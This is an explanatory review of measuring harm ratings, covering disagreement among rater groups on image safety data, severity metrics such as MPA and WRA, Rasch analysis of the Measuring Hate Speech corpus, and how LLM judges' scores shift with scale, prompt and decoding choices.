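The researchers favoured images that had divided the trained raters, or that the trained raters considered safe but the person who submitted them did not. The recruited raters' agreement coefficient was only 0.24, but they would probably agree more on ordinary images.

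| Average rating | Men | Women | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to me | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Harmful to others | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

The gap between Black and White raters is 0.43 for harm to themselves and 0.20 for harm to others. The gap between women and men is also smaller for harm to others, at 0.09 compared with 0.23. A general habit of choosing high levels would affect both answers, so at least part of the gap for harm to themselves probably reflects perceived harm.

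### Disagreement at different cut points

Groups can agree that an image is harmful and still disagree about whether to block it. Mishra and colleagues published all 35 ratings of one dataset image that a model generated from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory".

| Share giving this rating | Men (17) | Women (18) | Everyone (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 76% | 94% | 86% |
| 3 or more | 29% | 61% | 46% |
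| 4 | 6% | 28% | 17% |

Most women would call the image unsafe whether the cut point is 2 or 3, but most men would call it unsafe at 2 and not at 3.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compares the recruited raters' most common rating for each image with the trained raters' label. At every cut point, the two groups disagreed most about images showing bias or stereotypes. The recruited raters found many of these images harmful when the trained raters had called them safe. The recruited raters also often gave a 0 to violent images that the trained raters had called unsafe.

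Some groups used the ends of the scale more, and others used the middle. Black raters gave the most ratings of 3 or 4. White raters gave the fewest, but trained raters were more likely to have also called the images they rated that high unsafe. The paper suggests that White raters may be better at discerning severity. However, they may instead have a higher rater threshold, needing to see more harm before choosing a high level. Someone who gives a 3 or 4 only to blatant cases will have few of those ratings disputed, even if they are no better at judging the rest.

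### Two tests of a rater's levels

Mishra and colleagues devised two metrics to test whether raters give higher levels to more severe items. Both metrics need a reference label of safe or unsafe for each item, which can come from trained raters or from the rest of the crowd.

Monotonic precision area (MPA) measures whether a higher level means a higher chance of a violation. The precision of a level is the share of items at exactly that level that the reference calls unsafe. The metric compares each level's precision with the highest precision reached so far among the levels below it:

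Y(s) = sum, for i from 0 to s − 1, of [precision(s) − highest precision at levels 0 to i]

MPA = sum of Y(s) over all levels / largest possible sum

The largest possible sum is 6 on a five-level scale, and a negative result counts as 0.

Weighted recall area (WRA) measures whether the levels separate unsafe items from safe ones:

WRA = sum over all levels s of (share of unsafe items rated s) × (share of safe items rated below s)

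This equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher level than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes, is the same except that it counts each tie as one half.

Suppose two people each rate 100 safe and 100 unsafe images.

| Level | A: safe | A: unsafe | A: precision | B: safe | B: unsafe | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
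| 0 | 60 | 5 | 8% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 33% | 1 | 24 | 96% |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 63% | 2 | 23 | 92% |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 83% | 3 | 22 | 88% |
| 4 | 2 | 35 | 95% | 4 | 21 | 84% |

Rater B is good at telling safe images from unsafe ones but seems to choose among levels 1 to 4 almost at random. B's precision even falls slightly as the level rises. Y(1) is 0.96 − 0.10, or 0.86, and Y(2) is (0.92 − 0.10) + (0.92 − 0.96), or 0.78. Y(3) is 0.62 and Y(4) is 0.38. The sum is 2.64, which gives B an MPA of 0.44, compared with 0.75 for A.

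Raters A and B have almost the same WRA (0.84 and 0.83) and the same AUROC (0.89), but an operator who blocked only images rated 4 would stop 35 unsafe images using A's ratings and 21 using B's, with more false alarms. An evaluator who checked only AUROC would miss this difference.

MPA also depends on how raters use the scale. In Mishra and colleagues' code, a rater who gives every safe image a 0 and every unsafe image a 4 gets a perfect WRA of 1 but an MPA of only 0.17, because the rater never uses the three levels in between. WRA depends on scale use too. When Mishra and colleagues simulated raters who lowered some of their higher ratings, WRA fell considerably while MPA hardly changed.

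### Which groups scored low

Measured against the trained raters, the Latinx and East Asian rater groups had the lowest MPA. Their WRA was similar to that of the other groups, so they separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well, but their higher severity ratings were a less reliable sign of a violation.

When Mishra and colleagues tested the same ratings against those of the crowd, meaning everyone outside the group being tested, groups of Black raters had the lowest scores on both metrics. They converted the crowd's ratings to safe or unsafe at each of four cut points and averaged the results.

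The type of harm made a larger difference to MPA than ethnicity did. The table uses the trained raters as the reference.

| Ethnic group | MPA: sexual | MPA: violent | MPA: bias | WRA: sexual | WRA: violent | WRA: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
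| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Every ethnic group had its lowest MPA on images showing bias. This may be because bias is hard to grade, or because the guidelines define it differently than the annotators do.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a much larger dataset from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). For that dataset, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each comment has five ratings. There were no trained raters, so Mishra and colleagues had to use the crowd's ratings as the reference.

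Groups of raters who considered religion important and groups of LGBTQ+ raters had lower MPA and gave higher ratings in general. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had found that the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others. These groups may have given high ratings to comments that most other people thought mild, which would lower the precision of their upper levels when measured against the crowd's ratings. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the best combined scores.

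Standard measures would not have shown most of this. Across the groups in the toxicity data, AUROC and Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) each correlated above 0.7 with WRA but below 0.1 with MPA. In the image data, they also tracked WRA but did not reflect MPA well.

### Noise or a different view of harm

A group with low scores may choose levels carelessly, or it may have a consistent view of harm that differs from the reference. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics can't be used to determine why groups differ, and warn against using the metrics to exclude groups that score low.

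Groups of Black raters had the lowest scores only when the crowd supplied the reference. Careless raters should score badly against any reference, so this is some evidence that carelessness does not explain the low scores. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may judge severity differently from historically marginalised groups, and that the guidelines may cover those groups' concerns better than the crowd does.

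Rastogi and colleagues found that Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed more with one another (0.33) than with everyone else (0.24). Carelessness would have lowered their agreement with one another, so a shared view of harm is a more likely explanation for their ratings. East Asian raters aged 44 and over agreed less with one another (0.19) than with other people (0.23). That could be noise, but it could also reflect a mixture of views, since the group included people whom the recruitment platform listed as Middle Eastern as well as people it listed as East Asian.

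A group can have a low MPA even when each of its members is perfectly consistent. In the image dataset, each of the 30 groups typically gave only one rating per image, so a group's ratings came from about twenty people who mostly rated different images. Suppose half of them rate safe images 0 and unsafe ones 1, while the other half rate safe images 2 and unsafe ones 3. Every rater orders the images correctly, but the group's precision is 0% at a rating of 0, 100% at 1, 0% at 2 and 100% at 3, which gives an MPA of 0.17.

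The raters' comments are better evidence of what they found harmful than their ratings are. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments. One rater saw a distorted face and called the image "not harmful at all", while another thought a distorted face in a different image was a sign of pain. Some raters commented on the prompt despite instructions to focus on the image. Two raters could therefore both give an image a 2 but have different harms in mind.

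Researchers could measure scale use more directly by asking everyone to rate the same few descriptions. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) did this for a life satisfaction scale. For harm, people would have to agree on how harmful each description is, or the test would again mix differences in scale use with differences in perceived harm.

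### What a single label hides

Many datasets reduce several ratings to their average, median or most common level. For the stubbed-toe image, the most common rating is 2, which hides that most of the women rated it 3 or 4.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated how often this kind of loss would change a safety decision. They drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and used a cut point to decide whether each average counted as safe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two sets led to opposite decisions in at least half the runs. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else would probably have marked safe. That is only 5 to 6% of the bias images for each group, but collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not correct the error.

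Kumar, Kelley and colleagues used the median of five ratings as a comment's overall toxicity. All five people agreed on only 28% of the comments with a median of "not at all toxic". If three people choose "not at all toxic" and two choose "extremely toxic", the median and the most common rating are both "not at all toxic". The average is 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, the same as when two people choose 1 and three choose 2. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a comment that may be a serious attack only some readers recognise from one that everybody finds mildly unpleasant.

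Averaging also gives more influence to annotators who use the ends of the scale. An annotator who switches between 0 and 4 can move a five-person average by 0.8, while one who stays between 1 and 3 can move it by only 0.4. In a majority vote on whether an image deserves a 4, the annotator who stays between 1 and 3 never votes yes.

A dataset can avoid these losses by keeping every rating with an anonymous identifier for the rater. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that individual annotation patterns disappear once a dataset drops the identifiers. With identifiers, Rasch and graded response models can estimate how readily each person chooses a higher level. Mishra and colleagues object that graded response models put everyone on a single scale of severity, so a rater with a different view of harm appears to be making errors.

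## Rasch tests of whether harm categories mark distinct levels

A rater given five levels may be able to tell only three of them apart. Agreement coefficients can hide this, and Mishra and colleagues' metrics detect it only if every item has a reference label. Rasch models can test for this using only the ratings. They estimate how harmful each item is and how readily each rater chooses higher levels, and they show whether each level is ever the most likely choice.

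### From latent severity to a rating

Let θ be a message's latent (true but unobserved) severity. Four cut points divide the severity scale into five levels, numbered 0 to 4. A rater perceives θ with some error and reports the level that contains the perceived value, as in Sun and colleagues' simulations.

The graded response model turns this idea directly into an equation. If P_k is the probability that the rater chooses level k or higher, then

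log(P_k / (1 − P_k)) = a × (θ − b_k)

where b_k is the cut point below level k, and the slope a is larger when raters make smaller errors. The cut points always come out in order, because nobody can be more likely to choose "3 or higher" than "2 or higher".

Rasch models compare neighbouring levels instead. The many-facet version, which John Michael Linacre developed in the late 1980s for ratings by human judges, is

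log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

where p_k is the probability of choosing exactly level k. The other terms are:

- θ is the latent severity of the message.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. Few messages get a high rating for "calls for genocide", so that question is more difficult than "is disrespectful".
- α is the rater threshold. Rasch researchers call it the rater's severity, so in their papers a "severe" rater is one who flags less.
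- τ_k is the category threshold, the extra difficulty of moving from level k − 1 to level k.

All four are measured in logits, the units of log odds. Adding one logit to θ multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighbouring levels over the lower by about 2.7.

Suppose a question has δ = 0 and category thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a message has θ = 1. For a rater with α = 0, the log odds of the four steps are 4, 2, 0 and −2. These make the rater about 55 times as likely to choose 1 as 0, 7.4 times as likely to choose 2 as 1, as likely to choose 3 as 2, and 0.14 times as likely to choose 4 as 3. Because the five probabilities must add up to 1, these ratios give the middle row of the table.

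| Rater threshold α | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% |
| 0 | 0% | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| 1 | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% |

The raters in the first and last rows would give this message the same rating only 24% of the time, even though the model assumes they see the same severity. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) therefore aim for consistency within each rater rather than agreement between raters, so that a single number can describe a rater's habits and the model can subtract it.

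Raising δ by 1 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising α by 1. Unless raters overlap in what they rate, a reluctant rater cannot be distinguished from a difficult question or a batch of mild messages.

The graded response model can also include rater thresholds, and it usually gives each question its own slope, which helps it fit the data. Kennedy and colleagues rejected it because, when slopes differ, one question can be harder than another for mild comments and easier for extreme ones, so the questions have no fixed order. The Rasch model they used gives every question the same slope, and they treated a poor fit as a fault in the questions or the raters.

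### Levels that are never the most likely choice

The category thresholds in a Rasch model can be out of order. An example in *ordered categories disordered thresholds* (2014) swaps the middle two of the thresholds used above, giving −3, 1, −1 and 3. For a message with θ = 0, this lowers the probability of level 2 from 56% to 15% and raises levels 1 and 3 to 41% each. Level 2 is not the most likely choice for any message, because it is more likely than level 1 only when θ is above 1, and more likely than level 3 only when θ is below −1.

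Disordered thresholds suggest that raters tend to skip a level. Its definition may be too narrow, its label may be vague, or raters may be unable to tell it apart from the levels next to it.

The level may still be in the right place. Another way to locate the levels is to find the severity at which a rater becomes more likely than not to choose a given level or higher. In the swapped example, these points are in order, at about −3.0, −0.2, 0.2 and 3.0. Level 2 still lies between levels 1 and 3 but covers only a third of a logit, compared with two before the swap.

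Linacre (1997), in *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds*, gives eight checks for deciding whether to merge levels. ("Andrich thresholds" are the category thresholds τ_k, named after the psychometrician David Andrich.) He applies them to 105 ratings of people's creativity from a 1954 textbook. The scale had nine levels, of which only the lowest, middle and highest had names.

| Check | Result for the creativity ratings |
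|---|---|
| Each level has at least 10 ratings | Six of the nine levels have fewer |
| Ratings form a regular distribution | Uneven, with 84 of the 105 ratings at odd-numbered levels |
| The average score of the people rated rises with each level | It falls three times, most sharply from level 5 to level 6 |
| Each level's outfit, a measure of surprising ratings that should be near 1, is below 2 | Levels 2 and 6 fail, at 2.7 and 4.1 |
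| Category thresholds rise | They fall at every other step |
| Ratings predict scores, and scores predict ratings | The average score at level 6 is 0.63 logits below what the model expects |
| Thresholds rise by at least 1.4 logits | They do not |
| Thresholds rise by less than 5 logits | No gap is that wide |

The minimum of 1.4 logits applies to a three-level scale. Linacre's general formula puts the minimum for a five-level scale at 0.8 to 1.0.

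Linacre considers rising average scores essential for accurate measurement, but rates ordered thresholds only as "helpful", and only for predicting how the next sample will behave. The creativity scale fails both checks. People rated 6 had lower average scores than people rated 5, which is a more serious problem than a level covering a narrow range.

### Whether disorder means a faulty scale

*The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy* (Adams, Wu and Wilson, 2012) describes considerable controversy over how to interpret disordered thresholds. Some researchers see disorder as inconsistent with the intended order of the levels. Their case is reasonable, because a five-level scale implies that each level is the best description of some messages. If "medium" is never the most likely rating, a moderator who reads "medium" learns little about how harmful the message is. *Rating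 Scales, Disordering and Inferential Falsification* quotes Andrich as saying that nothing in the model forces the estimated thresholds to be in order. Ordered thresholds are therefore a finding about how raters used the levels.

Linacre replies that defining a category narrowly produces disordered thresholds, which do not mean that the categories themselves are out of order. *Step Disordering and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds* makes the same argument using a three-level scale. If the middle level covers only a narrow range, ordinary rating errors put many of its cases in the levels on either side, and the thresholds reverse even though all the raters understand the scale.

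Narrow levels can be useful in harm ratings. A platform might define "high" as a threat against a named person and "critical" as the same threat with a time and place. Few messages would be rated "high" and the thresholds might reverse, but merging the two levels would mix messages that need a call to the police with those that don't. Linacre also says analysts should consider what the levels mean when deciding whether to merge them, and warns that each merger discards information.

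The usual argument for merging categories is that having too many levels adds noise. According to *Communication Validity and Rating Scales*, people given too many options choose in idiosyncratic ways, such as preferring odd or even numbers, as the creativity raters seem to have done. *Combining and Splitting Categories* describes an opposing school that treats the original scale as fixed, so analysts must accept or reject it as a whole.

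An experiment on self-esteem suggests that merging response levels helps a little, but choosing the right number in advance helps more. Colvin and Gorgun (2020), in *Collapsing Scale Categories*, randomly assigned 991 people to answer the same ten questions with four, six or eight levels. One of the six levels and three of the eight were never the most likely choice. Colvin and Gorgun used Linacre's guidelines to merge both versions down to four levels. The merged scores correlated slightly better with a second self-esteem questionnaire than the unmerged scores did, but scores from the original four-level version correlated best.

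Merging two rating levels can suit one group of raters but make measurement worse for another. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared how 6,245 Korean adults and 1,300 personas played by an LLM rated their own digital skills on four levels. People chose the lowest level in 14 to 22% of their answers, and the LLM chose it in at most 0.3%. A developer who piloted the questionnaire on the LLM would have merged the two lowest levels. When Song and Hong merged them in the human data, 26% of people got the lowest possible score for computer skills. The internal consistency of the LLM's answers, about 0.94, did not reveal this problem. A team that pilots a harm scale on an LLM could similarly merge levels that its human annotators use well.

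### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The largest Rasch study of harm ratings produced the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 annotators in the United States rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Kennedy and colleagues began with a theory of eight ordered levels: supportive speech, counterspeech, neutral speech, bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. They then wrote ten questions meant to cover different parts of that range. Nine had five answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the tenth asked whether the comment was hate speech (yes, no or unclear).

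Each annotator rated 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set that hundreds of other annotators also rated, and the other 20 typically had four ratings each. This overlap linked all the annotators, so the model could estimate their thresholds on one scale.

The first column of figures below shows the difficulties that Kennedy and colleagues estimated. The second shows how many levels remain in the recoding that *Rating the Raters* later used to analyze the human ratings.

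| Question | Difficulty in logits | Levels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 | 5 |
| Disrespectful | −2.26 | 5 |
| Attacks the group | −1.10 | 4 |
| Insulting | −0.94 | 4 |
| Calls the group inferior | −0.51 | 2 |
| Dehumanising | 0.61 | 2 |
| Humiliating | 0.63 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 2 |
| Calls for violence | 2.22 | 2 |
| Calls for genocide | 3.11 | 2 |

The order of difficulty matched what Kennedy and colleagues had expected, which is some evidence of validity. The questions about violence and genocide were the most difficult, so comments rated high on those were usually rated high on the others too.

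The individual levels worked less well. Kennedy and colleagues merged answer options on several questions based on fit statistics, and concluded that annotators had trouble telling some of the options apart. They attributed this to the subjective wording of options such as "agree" and "strongly agree." When the question is whether a comment calls for violence, "strongly agree" could mean that the call is extreme or that the annotator is certain it is there, so the answers may mix harm severity with confidence.

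The theory's eight levels were not all distinct either. Average scores in the reference set rose from level to level, but hostility scored almost the same as dehumanisation, and violence almost the same as genocide. Kennedy and colleagues considered merging each pair.

The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, a revised version of the paper, take this to mean that the scale can distinguish five or six groups of comments. The standard calculation first compares the spread of true scores with the typical error:

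separation = √(0.94 / 0.06) ≈ 4.0

number of groups = (4 × separation + 1) / 3 ≈ 5.6

This reliability estimate may be too high. The model treats an annotator's ten answers about a comment as independent, but someone who finds a comment repellent may give it high ratings on every question. Kennedy and colleagues say that a model that accounts for this dependence would estimate the reliability more accurately.

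The fit also depends on whose ratings the researchers kept. Each annotator has an infit statistic, which is near 1 if their answers are about as random as the model expects. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team removed annotators whose infit was below 0.37 or above 1.9, as well as those who worked too quickly, had extreme thresholds or failed other checks. That left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. Most of those removed were probably careless, but someone with a consistent but unusual idea of hate speech could also have a high infit.

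### Nine LLMs answer the same questions

*Rating the Raters* gave the corpus's questions to nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rated up to 5,990 comments, mostly in English. It rated each comment only once, so the results do not show how much its ratings would change on a second run.

The researchers first fitted a Rasch model to the LLM ratings alone, merging the levels as they had for the human ratings. The comment scores had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scores, so LLMs and people ranked the comments in nearly the same order. The researchers then estimated category thresholds for the unmerged levels. The table compares the results for the nine five-level questions with Krippendorff's alpha, which they calculated on 70 reference comments.

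| Question | LLM thresholds | LLM alpha | Human alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | In order | 0.860 | 0.779 |
| Disrespectful | In order | 0.874 | 0.810 |
| Attacks the group | In order | 0.759 | 0.710 |
| Humiliating | In order | 0.820 | 0.635 |
| Insulting | One step reversed | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| Calls the group inferior | One step reversed | 0.734 | 0.542 |
| Dehumanising | No overall order | 0.723 | 0.553 |
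| Calls for violence | No overall order | 0.758 | 0.697 |
| Calls for genocide | No overall order | 0.547 | 0.640 |

The LLMs agreed about as well on calls for violence (alpha 0.758) as on attacks (0.759), but only the attack question had ordered thresholds. Alpha can be high when raters agree on which comments call for violence at all, even if they choose haphazardly between "agree" and "strongly agree". The alphas alone would therefore give no reason to distrust the five levels of the violence question, though the low alpha for genocide would have been a warning about that question.

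The researchers calculated the correlation of 0.916 after reducing those three questions to yes or no, so it does not show that the disorder is harmless. It supports using the LLMs' yes/no answers about violence to help rank comments, but provides no evidence about the levels in between.

The disorder also appears in human ratings. The recoding of those ratings cut several questions to two levels, including dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so the questions are probably the cause. On humiliation and attacks, the LLMs used all five levels in order, whereas the recoding of the human ratings merged some of them.

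### Readier to flag, except for the gravest harms

The researchers placed the LLMs on the human scale by fixing the comment scores and question difficulties at their human values. All nine LLMs had lower rater thresholds than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to people, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest away, at −1.27. Compared with a rater at zero, GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels were 1.2 times as high, and Llama 3.3 70B's were 3.6 times as high. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds, with a correlation of 0.52.

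LLMs may flag other kinds of content less readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the nine, but Gemini models judged the stereotypes in *StereoTales* more leniently than people did.

A single threshold for each LLM also misses differences between questions. When the researchers let each LLM's threshold vary by question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. Every LLM was more likely to label comments "hate speech" than its overall threshold predicted, but most were less likely than predicted to label them dehumanising or a call for violence or genocide. For example, one comment insults an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine LLMs did. The researchers suggest that LLMs interpret the most serious questions literally and apply the general label "hate speech" broadly. Subtracting one number per model,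 as a basic Rasch analysis does, would therefore overcorrect some answers and make others worse.

### Question order and the group under attack

The LLMs' thresholds also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers reversed the questionnaire, so that it started with genocide and ended with sentiment, most models became less likely to choose higher levels. The change was significant for the four least capable of the nine models (Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B), whose odds of giving a higher rating fell by factors of 1.31 to 1.84.

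At the larger factor, a model that had been equally likely to choose "agree" or "strongly agree" would choose "strongly agree" about 35% of the time. Question order may not explain the whole change, because the reversed prompt also left out an example about comparing people to animals from the dehumanisation question.

Finally, the researchers tested whether each LLM's threshold depended on which of 14 groups a comment targeted. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference, compared with at most about 13 expected by chance. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall thresholds predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models generally flagged comments about Black people less readily than predicted, while the less capable ones flagged them more readily.

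These differences are relative to the human scores, so they do not show whether the annotators or the models are biased. If annotators overlooked some hostility towards Muslims, a model that detected it would appear to flag too many comments. The differences still matter to an operator who uses the same cut point for every comment, because two comments with the same human score could fall on different sides of it depending on whom they target.

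### One dimension of hatefulness

The Rasch model places all ten questions on a single line from supportive to genocidal, so it predicts that a comment that calls for killing a group is also insulting and disrespectful. Most such comments are, but an extremist might argue for extermination in calm, bureaucratic language. That comment could get high ratings for violence and genocide and low ones for insult, and its total could match that of a crude insult with no threat. If every question is answered, two comments with the same total from the same annotators get the same Rasch score, whichever questions the points came from.

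The correlations between the questions suggest that a single dimension approximates some harms better than others. In Kennedy and colleagues' data, violence and genocide correlated at 0.93, and insult and disrespect at 0.89, but the most weakly related pair of questions correlated at only 0.31. A platform that removes threats but tolerates insults would need to look at the violence answers separately, because the overall score could rank severe insults above a calmly worded threat.

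## What happens when an LLM judge's scale or prompt changes

On the hate speech questionnaire, reversing the order of the questions made some LLMs less likely to choose high levels. Evaluators regularly change other details, such as the number of levels, the range of the numbers or a word in the rubric, and often assume that the ratings stay comparable. Most experiments that test this assumption use summaries and chatbot answers, though a few include toxic or unsafe content.

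### From a prompt to a level

An evaluator gives the LLM a prompt containing the text to rate, a rubric describing the levels, and an instruction to answer with a number. The LLM then assigns a probability to every token (a word, a number, or part of a word) that could come next. On a five-level severity scale, it might give "2" a probability of 40% and "4" a probability of 25%.

With greedy decoding, the program picks the most likely token, also called the mode. With sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a level with a probability of 25% comes up in about a quarter of runs. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. The program can also calculate the mean score, weighting each level by its probability, instead of picking a single token.

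Some prompts have the judge write a short explanation before the score, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The probability the judge assigns to each level then depends on that explanation.

### The most likely score and the mean score

Suppose an LLM judge rates the severity of two messages. Message A is the ambulance message from the sports club, which could be a joke or a serious threat. Message B is a crude insult.

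| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 5% | 40% | 15% | 25% | 15% | 2 | 3.05 |
| Message B | 10% | 25% | 60% | 5% | 0% | 3 | 2.60 |

An operator that sends every message rated 3 or more to a moderator would send only the insult if it used the most likely score, and only the possible threat if it used the mean. If it sampled a score instead, the decision would depend partly on chance. Message A would get at least a 3 in 55% of runs, and two runs would give it the same level only 27% of the time.

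*TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can have the same most likely score. For example, a message with a 95% probability of level 2 would get a 2, but so would a message with a 40% chance of being a 4 or 5, as long as 2 was still its most likely level.

One weakness of the mean is that it treats the levels as evenly spaced. Message A's mean of 3.05 also suggests moderate harm, the least plausible reading of a message that is either banter or a threat. An operator concerned only with levels 4 and 5 could instead add their probabilities, which gives 40% for message A and 5% for message B. If those probabilities were calibrated, the operator could compare them with a threshold based on how serious it considers each kind of error.

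*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two kinds of score on pairs of replies where the better reply was already known. Four LLMs scored each reply from 1 to 9. A judge earned one point for scoring the better reply higher and half a point for a tie. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the safety pairs in the RewardBench benchmark.

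| Judge | Explanation first: most likely score | Explanation first: mean | Score only: most likely score | Score only: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3 | 90.3 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 73.0 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.9 | 79.9 | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 65.9 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.6 |

When the judges gave only a score, the mean did better for all four, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. When they explained their reasoning before scoring, using the mean improved results only for GPT-4o and worsened them for Llama. Across all the settings in the study, including those where the judge compared two replies directly, the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases.

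Taking the mean of a judge's score distribution helps less when the judge writes an explanation before scoring, because the explanation narrows the distribution. Across RewardBench, GPT-4o's scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 levels without an explanation and 0.3 with one. If an explanation of message A starts by calling it typical gym banter, a rating of 4 becomes very unlikely, so the mean adds little information. All four judges date from 2024, and newer models that reason at length before answering may have even narrower distributions.

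These judges scored the general quality of replies, so the results show that the mean retains useful detail but not that it measures severity. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually did better than a single decoded score.

An evaluator who can't see the token probabilities can estimate the mean by running the judge repeatedly. For message A, the average of ten independent runs would have a standard error of about 0.4 levels, so it would often fall on the wrong side of a cut point at 3.

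### Nine levels or ninety-nine

Wang and colleagues also gave the judges 99 levels instead of nine. The table covers all of RewardBench, with no explanations. The "rounded mean" is the mean rounded to the nearest level.

| Judge | Score used | Ties with 9 levels | Ties with 99 levels | Accuracy with 9 levels | Accuracy with 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely | 17% | 20% | 84.0 | 81.7 |
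| GPT-4o | Rounded mean | 16% | 3% | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | Mean | Not reported | Not reported | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most likely | 35% | 24% | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rounded mean | 26% | 7% | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean | Not reported | Not reported | 79.3 | 79.3 |

Increasing the scale from nine levels to 99 did not make the most likely score more accurate. GPT-4o gave more ties on the longer scale, perhaps because it used the same few scores repeatedly. The rounded mean improved because rounding to 99 levels discards less information than rounding to nine.

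The unrounded mean on the nine-level scale did at least as well as any 99-level score in the table. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two replies tied on the nine-level scale, the better reply still had the higher mean 72% of the time. An evaluator who wants finer ratings from an LLM may therefore do better to keep a short scale and save the probability of each score than to ask for a number out of a hundred.

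### Three ranges with fractions allowed

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six LLMs to score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The LLMs included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, including ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for testing hate speech detectors. Each student used all three scales, in random order.

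The study measures agreement using the version of the intraclass correlation that counts differences in strictness as disagreement. To compare people with LLMs, it first averages the scores within each group.

| Scale | Among people | Among LLMs | People and LLMs, all items | People and LLMs, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.832 |
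| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.834 |

People and LLMs agreed best on the 0–5 scale, both overall and on ToxiGen. However, Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give a statement 3.7 out of 5, which is as precise as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore tests the range of the numbers, not the number of levels, and isn't evidence that six levels are better than 101. If raters mostly used whole numbers anyway, the scales differed in both range and number of levels, and the results can't separate the two effects.

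The ToxiGen differences are also small for a sample of 25 statements. With so few statements, an intraclass correlation of 0.862 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.94. Using the same statements on every scale makes the comparison more precise than that interval suggests, but a gap of 0.03 could still easily be due to chance.

Random variation in the LLMs' answers could also produce gaps this large. Li and colleagues reran two of the models at four temperatures and concluded that temperature made little difference. But Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 across the four runs, a wider spread than the largest gap between scales for all the LLMs together.

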